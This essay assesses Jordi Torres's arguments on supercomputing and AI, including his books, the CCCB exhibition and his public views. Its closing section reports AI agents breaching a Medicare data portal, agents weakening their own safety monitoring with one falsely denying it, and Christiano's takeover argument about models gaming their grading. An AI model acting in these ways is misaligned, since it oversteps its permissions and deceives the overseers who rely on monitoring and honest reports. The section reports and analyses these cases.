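Torres discloses that he used ChatGPT, Google Gemini, NotebookLM, Google Translate and Grammarly for the writing, illustrations and language editing. He says that he conceived, structured and reviewed all the content and figures himself. In the epilogue, he writes that AI helped him explore alternatives, refine explanations and sustain a breadth and depth that would otherwise have been difficult. He adds that AI alone could not have written the book, "at least not yet". In the disclosure, he doesn't say which passages or figures the tools helped with, so readers can't judge how much they contributed.

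### Is AI at its core a supercomputing problem?

In *The Four Axes of the Book*, Torres states his central argument that training modern AI models is "at its core, a supercomputing problem". In the epilogue, he makes the much broader claim that this is true of artificial intelligence as a whole.

The claim about training is easy to defend for large models. A model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, needs 140 gigabytes for the weights alone. Each GPU in MareNostrum 5 has 64 gigabytes of memory, according to *MareNostrum 5 ACC*, its entry in TOP500's ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers. Training such a model therefore requires dividing it among GPUs and coordinating them, the kind of problem supercomputing specialists have worked on for decades.

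For AI as a whole, Torres has to show that computing power has driven progress more than new ideas or data have. In his preface he writes that new algorithmic ideas are no longer the main constraint. His 2018 comparison of two machines at the BSC shows how fast the hardware improved. In 2012 MareNostrum 3 had a peak speed of 1.1 petaflops in 36 racks, or about 0.03 petaflops per rack. By 2018 a GPU section of MareNostrum 4 reached 1.5 petaflops in three racks, or 0.5 per rack, about 16 times as much. (Torres misprints the first speed as 1.1 × 10¹² operations per second, when 1.1 petaflops is 1.1 × 10¹⁵.)

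These are theoretical peaks, and the older machine used ordinary processors, so only programs that suit GPUs, such as neural networks, could gain that much. A 16-fold gain in six years is a doubling every 18 months, but an OpenAI analysis that Torres cites found that the computation used in the largest training runs was doubling about every three and a half months. Most of that growth must have come from using more chips and running them for longer. This supports his emphasis on parallel machines, but it doesn't show how much of the progress in AI came from the extra computation. Torres concedes that the revival of AI was "not only due to Supercomputing", and names large amounts of data as another cause. The Barcelona Supercomputing Center also listed new algorithms when it announced his 2023 book for general readers.

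Better algorithms have made a large difference. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) found that matching the 2012 ImageNet winner took 44 times less computation in 2019 than in 2012. That is a bigger gain than Torres's 16-fold improvement per rack over a similar period. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated that the computation needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. They also found that growth in computation had contributed more to recent progress than better algorithms had. The two studies suggest that Torres is right about the importance of computation but wrong to play down algorithms.

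The advantage of a large computing budget may also shrink. MIT Sloan describes a simulation comparing a model trained on a $1,000 budget with one whose computing budget grows 3.6-fold each year. The gap between them peaks after about five years and then narrows. This projection depends on the simulation's assumptions.

A more direct challenge comes from Glenn Lockwood, who used to design AI training clusters at Microsoft and now works for the data-storage company VAST. In *AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all*, Lockwood (2026) argues that better models no longer require ever bigger machines. His main example is a very large model that OpenAI released in February 2025, after Microsoft built a new supercomputer to train the successor to GPT-4. The model cost 15 times as much per token (a word or piece of a word) as OpenAI's mainstream model, and OpenAI withdrew it within months. OpenAI's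 first reasoning model, which works through a problem in steps before answering, was far better received, and Lockwood thinks OpenAI trained it on a smaller, older machine.

He infers this from release dates and from what the companies didn't announce, and he describes the talk as part fact, part extrapolation and part editorial. One disappointing model is also weak evidence against scale in general. Lockwood notes that researchers now have scaling laws for reasoning and reinforcement learning, so extra computation can still improve a model if developers use it in other ways. He also agrees that big clusters save time, and estimates that a training run that takes a month on 10,000 GPUs would take three days on 100,000.

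Even the smaller cluster in that example has more than twice as many GPUs as MareNostrum 5, which has 4,480. Lockwood's argument therefore counts against building ever larger machines, but not against Torres's claim about training. However, AI clusters are becoming less like scientific supercomputers. Lockwood explains in *System architecture* that AI clusters rely heavily on storage inside each node, while scientific machines use a large shared file system. A specialist trained on one kind would have to relearn part of the job to work on the other.

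Torres accepts some of this. In *Looking Forward*, he warns against an "illusion of infinite scalability", calls energy the new bottleneck and says that small, well-adapted models are often more useful than the largest ones. He also writes that the cost of answering users' queries can exceed every other cost over a model's lifetime. Much of that work is moving to phones, laptops and local servers, without any need for a supercomputer. The book mostly leaves out this work and concentrates on training, so its evidence supports the thesis only for training.

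## Popular writing and public views on AI, from 2023

Part of Torres's job is to explain supercomputing to the public. By July 2023 he was an expert adviser in the office of Mateo Valero, director of the Barcelona Supercomputing Center (BSC). The BSC says his task is to strengthen the "external and internal communication" of its research in HPC and AI. The CCCB describes his role as communicating and popularising the BSC's research.

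### The exhibition at the CCCB

His largest audience probably came through "AI: Artificial Intelligence", an exhibition that the CCCB and the Barcelona Supercomputing Center (BSC) co-produced. It ran from 18 October 2023 to 17 March 2024, according to the BSC, and grew out of a 2019 exhibition at the Barbican Centre in London. The CCCB's exhibition page, *AI*, lists Torres as scientific adviser and Lluís Nacenta as curator. Visitors could try 25 interactive installations and smell the flowers of a tree that died out in the last century. Participants included Amanda Duarte, whose doctorate on sign language Torres had co-supervised.

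The exhibition drew 114,468 visitors, according to the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, making it the second most visited in the CCCB's thirty years, well behind one on Stanley Kubrick and 939 visitors ahead of one on the century of cinema. It is unclear how much Torres shaped it. Two other researchers, Ulises Cortés and Darío García, advised on its timeline of AI's history. Torres co-wrote the exhibition book, Nacenta, Torres Viñals and colleagues' *IA* (2023), with six others, and he and Nacenta explained the subject in the CCCB's film *Lluís Nacenta and Jordi Torres talk about the cultural and scientific changes* (2023). According to Catalonia Today's *AI*, he wanted citizens to learn enough to have a say as European regulation approached, and he recommended the exhibition as a first step.

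### *La inteligencia artificial explicada a los humanos*

Six weeks before the exhibition opened, Torres published a book for general readers, *La inteligencia artificial explicada a los humanos* ("Artificial intelligence explained to humans", 2023). It appeared in Spanish and Catalan. The publisher, Plataforma Editorial (2023), presented the 136-page book as a kind of biography of AI. Torres writes in the preface that experts tend to explain AI too technically, while popularisers struggle to convey its substance in plain words. Many people use AI on their phones every day without knowing it, and he thinks this leaves them at its mercy.

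In each of the eight chapters, Torres answers a question. The early chapters cover the history of AI, from how the first AI came about to how programs learned by themselves. The later ones cover how AI became creative, whether it will ever think, whether its present effects should worry us and whether we could do without it. Torres divides the history into four paradigms: AI based on knowledge, on data, on experience (a program that improves at a game by playing it) and on "brute force". By brute force he means networks with billions of weights that need huge amounts of data and a supercomputer. This category is odd because it differs from AI based on data mainly in scale, but it lets him put supercomputers at the centre of AI's most recent history.

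He attributes AI's progress to algorithms, data and computing power, and argues, as he later does in his textbook, that computing power has set the pace. One of his examples is a Google translation network with 600 billion weights. Training it would take 22 years on one chip, he writes, but Google used 2,048 chips and finished in four days. The 22-year figure matches 2,048 times four days, or 22.4 years, so it assumes a perfect speedup, which large machines rarely achieve, as Torres's later exercise with 32 GPUs shows.

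Torres launched the book at the CCCB in a debate with Valero, the biologist Alfonso Valencia and Karina Gibert, who directs an AI research centre at the UPC. The BSC gave the audience as 400 in its English announcement and 500 in its Catalan one. The BSC says it produced the book, and Valero wrote the prologue. These connections are relevant when assessing the book's argument for more supercomputers.

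### Barack Obama and the next word

A language model is a neural network that learns from text to predict the next word, or piece of a word. Torres explains it through its training exercise, guessing a hidden word. Nobody has to label the examples, since the text already contains the answer. To write, the model predicts a word, adds it to the text and predicts again. Torres compares this with the way WhatsApp suggests how to continue a message.

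Torres gave Rada another example in March 2024. Rada had asked the free version of ChatGPT about him, and it had no specific information. Torres joked that Rada might be interviewing the wrong person, and explained that the model produces "Obama" after "Barack" because the two words appear together millions of times in its training text, whereas "Jordi Torres" hardly ever appears.

The model gives every word in its vocabulary a probability, and the probabilities add up to 1. In these invented examples, "Obama" might get 0.98 after "Barack", while after "Jordi Torres is a", "professor" might get 0.06 and "footballer" 0.05, with the rest spread over thousands of other words. Training penalises the model by −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the hidden word, so the penalty is 0.02 for "Obama" and 2.8 for "professor". It then adjusts the weights to gradually reduce these penalties,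 and a name that appears millions of times gets millions of adjustments.

Torres then told Rada that the model discards a word with a very low probability to avoid "hallucinations", which are plausible but false statements. That is misleading, because a model can pick "professor" or "footballer" however low the probabilities are, and then continue fluently from that made-up detail. ChatGPT is more likely to answer that it doesn't know when its developers have trained it to do so using people's judgments of its answers. Torres mentioned this human intervention a moment later.

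His other comparison is with a compressed file. The weights hold a compact version of the training text, compression loses detail, and the model fills the gaps with something plausible. This explains wrong dates and invented references well, but it works less well for abilities that go beyond the text. Torres notes in the book that GPT-3, the OpenAI model behind the first ChatGPT, learned to write passable program code although nobody had set out to teach it. A compressed copy of the internet also wouldn't contain a proof that nobody has written, yet in October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by a newer model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematical problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (2026).

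### Consciousness and the crowing cock

Torres's known statements on what AI is and what it threatens date from 2023 and 2024. In September 2023 he told El Periódico (2023) that AI algorithms are like a parrot that talks very well without understanding what it says or what causality is. In March 2024 he developed the point in an opinion article for the magazine Món Empresarial, using an example he credits to the computer scientist Judea Pearl. An AI can find that the rooster's crow and the sunrise go together, he writes, but can't tell which causes the other.

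The example works for a program that has only a record of crowing times and sunrises. The crow often comes first, and the record doesn't show what would happen if somebody silenced the cock. But a language model has also read what people have written about cocks, sunrises and thousands of other causes. In *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models* (2023), Kıcıman and colleagues found that a method based on OpenAI's models was right 97% of the time about which of two quantities, such as altitude and temperature, affects the other, though the models also made some simple mistakes that were hard to predict. Torres's claim that AI can't identify the cause was already wrong when he made it, although one can still make the weaker claim that the models repeat human knowledge without understanding it.

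He also told Rada that AI is "dumb" deep down, because a program that wins at chess can't play on a board of 8 by 9 squares. That is true of many chess programs, but it is weak evidence about language models, which can at least read the new rules.

Torres said that a conscious machine is impossible with current technology, citing the leading AI researcher Stuart Russell's view that building one would take several Einsteins. He treats self-awareness, common sense, reasoning and a grasp of cause and effect as one thing, but a machine may reason well without feeling anything, just as an animal may feel pain despite reasoning poorly. Scientists have no agreed test for consciousness, so nobody can show that a conscious machine is impossible with current technology.

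### Jobs, fake news and regulation

Torres doesn't dismiss long-term questions about AI, but he thinks others are more urgent, because people can already do terrible things with it. He told Rada that somebody could use their conversation alone to build a bot whose voice his own mother couldn't tell from his. He also worried that a few people were getting richer and richer from AI, and said that this, together with easily made fake news, could lead to a great social crisis.

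Torres expects AI to affect intellectual work much as earlier machines affected assembly lines, starting with his own computing students. The magazine TELOS printed a page of statements drawn from his book and from conversations with him, next to an editorial by its director, Zafra (2023). According to one of the statements, millions of employees will certainly have to retrain. Torres isn't against machines doing part of the work. He told Rada that his grandfather worked 80 hours a week and his son works 40, and asked whether that was good or bad. But that change took generations, and he conceded that AI is coming too fast for people who lose a job to move straight into another field.

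In his opinion article he called for regulation as soon as possible and gave the European Medicines Agency as a model. That model is demanding, because a company must show that a new medicine is safe and effective before selling it, and the trials usually take years. Yet the day before the article appeared, Torres told Rada that he didn't think AI's development had to slow down. He also wanted to end the practice of trying things out and seeing afterwards what happens. Checks before release would end that practice, but they would also delay some releases, so an agency like the one he describes would slow development somewhat.

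Torres describes himself as very antimilitarist and wants a ban on autonomous weapons. He also wants the law to guarantee actors a royalty when someone uses their voice. He approves of Europe's limits on facial recognition, but points out that the same technology interprets medical images.

Torres distrusts the technology leaders who call for caution. In March 2023 Elon Musk signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in developing systems more powerful than GPT-4. According to Torres, Musk was meanwhile asking Nvidia for thousands of AI chips. Torres also asked why Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had gone into the business if it worried him so much. It is fair to question the two men's motives, but whether a pause was a good idea doesn't depend on Musk's. Stuart Russell, whom Torres cites as an authority on machine consciousness, signed the same letter and was not building a rival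 AI company.

### Brute force after 2023

In September 2023, Torres told El Periódico that AI would change everything over the next ten years, though he didn't know how. He said generative AI had advanced by brute force, using more data and computing power, and he didn't believe this exponential growth would continue, because there weren't enough chips or data. Developers had already used almost everything on the internet, he said, and text written by AI was a poor substitute because a model trained on another model's mistakes becomes more likely to repeat them.

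Three years later, spending is still growing fast. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion on data centres and other capital projects in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. They plan to spend as much as $740 billion in 2026, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (2026). AI agents have also become more capable. The Remote Labor Index measures how often they complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best agent scored 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for its newest model in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

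Torres was right about one of the shortages. Android Authority reported in December 2026 that AI data centres had made memory chips so scarce that phones cost more. He was also right if "this exponential growth" meant the rate he gives in his book, which says the computation needed to train text generators doubles every three or four months. Budgets that less than double each year can't keep up with that 8- to 16-fold annual increase. However, his doubt has so far been a poor forecast of AI's progress. Developers found other uses for computation, such as reasoning models. His worry about AI-written text also matters less for mathematics and programming, where a computer can check many answers and discard the wrong ones.

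### GPT-3 and an hour of Netflix

Rada asked about the environmental impact, and Torres replied that the electricity used to train AI wasn't the problem. He said that if Netflix's nearly 10 million subscribers in Spain each watched an hour of a film, they would use as much electricity as it took to train GPT-3 once.

Published estimates support him. In *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021), Patterson and colleagues estimated that training GPT-3 used 1,287 megawatt-hours, or about 0.13 kilowatt-hours for each of 10 million subscribers. That falls between two estimates for an hour of streaming, the International Energy Agency's 0.077 kilowatt-hours (2020) and the Carbon Trust's 0.188 for Europe (2021).

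The comparison is less reassuring than it sounds, because GPT-3 dates from 2020 and developers have since trained much larger models. It also leaves out the electricity needed to answer users. Torres told Rada that learning took a lot of time and energy, but his later textbook places more emphasis on the resources needed to answer queries.

### European chips and supercomputers

Torres wants Europe to build its own AI. He quoted Valero's remark that Europeans are refereeing a match they aren't playing in. He told Rada that ChatGPT's models have their own morals and biases because they come from the company's data. He mentioned Aina, a project to develop language models for Catalan, and the hospitals in Barcelona where some doctors write in Catalan and others in Spanish or English.

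Torres said in the interview that Europe had three supercomputers, in Finland, Italy and Barcelona, as large as those of any big Californian company. This overstated Europe's position, because six days before the interview appeared, Meta had announced two clusters, each with 24,576 GPUs, more than five times as many as MareNostrum 5 has. The actual gap strengthens his case for more capacity.

More machines alone wouldn't make Europe independent, since MareNostrum 5 runs on chips from Nvidia and Intel. Torres therefore supports a European project to design chips. In Agenda Pública's *Mateo Valero* (2025), Valero, the BSC's director, predicts that Europe could have better chips than anyone else in ten years if it protects the market. In the meantime, that protection might force European researchers to pay more or use slower chips. Torres and Valero also work for a centre that would probably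 run some of the new machines and help design the chips. Governments should therefore also consult people outside the centre, though the two men's jobs are no reason to reject their argument.

### Autonomy and loss of control

Torres told Rada that nobody should give AI "absolute autonomy". Gibert had gone further at the launch of Torres's book, saying that AI shouldn't make any decisions on its own.

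Since then companies have deployed AI agents, programs that carry out a task in many steps without a person approving each one. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). In October OpenAI described two cases in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so, as ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

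These cases support Torres's instinct, but his rule would not have prevented them, because none of the agents had absolute autonomy. They also fit badly with his view that whether a powerful tool does good or harm depends on who uses it and why. In the monitoring cases, the instructions were routine, and the trouble came from how the agents acted on them.

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (2026). He argues that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. If more capable agents do the same, human supervision could become another obstacle to a high score.

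When Rada asked whether AI might one day regulate itself, Torres objected that the question assumed a self-aware machine, and that nothing suggested one was near. His objection doesn't answer Christiano's argument, which doesn't require a machine to be conscious, since a chess program blocks its opponent's plans without being aware of anything.

Torres's colleagues at the BSC are closer to his view. Diego Perino, who directs its AI Institute, said in September 2026 that "we are not close" to an AI catastrophe, in Europa Press' *Diego Perino (Barcelona Supercomputing Center)* (2026). Cristian Canton, who is responsible for AI research at the centre and used to work at Meta, told del Castillo in *Cristian Canton, ingeniero y exjefe de IA en Meta* (2026) that AI isn't going to kill us all and that the real risk is misuse by people with bad intentions. Opinion in Catalonia is divided, though.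 Ariadna Font Llitjós worries that AI will slip out of our hands, according to the headline of Fulls d'Enginyeria's *Em preocupa que la IA se’ns escapi de les mans* (2026).

The incidents of 2026 show that misuse isn't the only danger, but they don't show whether Perino or Christiano is right. Australia's prime minister called the direct effects of the Medicare breach minor, and an agent that oversteps its instructions is a long way from one that could take over. Some remedies make sense on either view. In Agencia SINC's *Distracción, ‘marketing’ y cero responsabilidades*, three Spanish experts dismiss talk of extinction as a smokescreen, yet want the law to hold developers directly responsible for hacks by their language models. Such a law would also give developers a reason to keep their agents under control.
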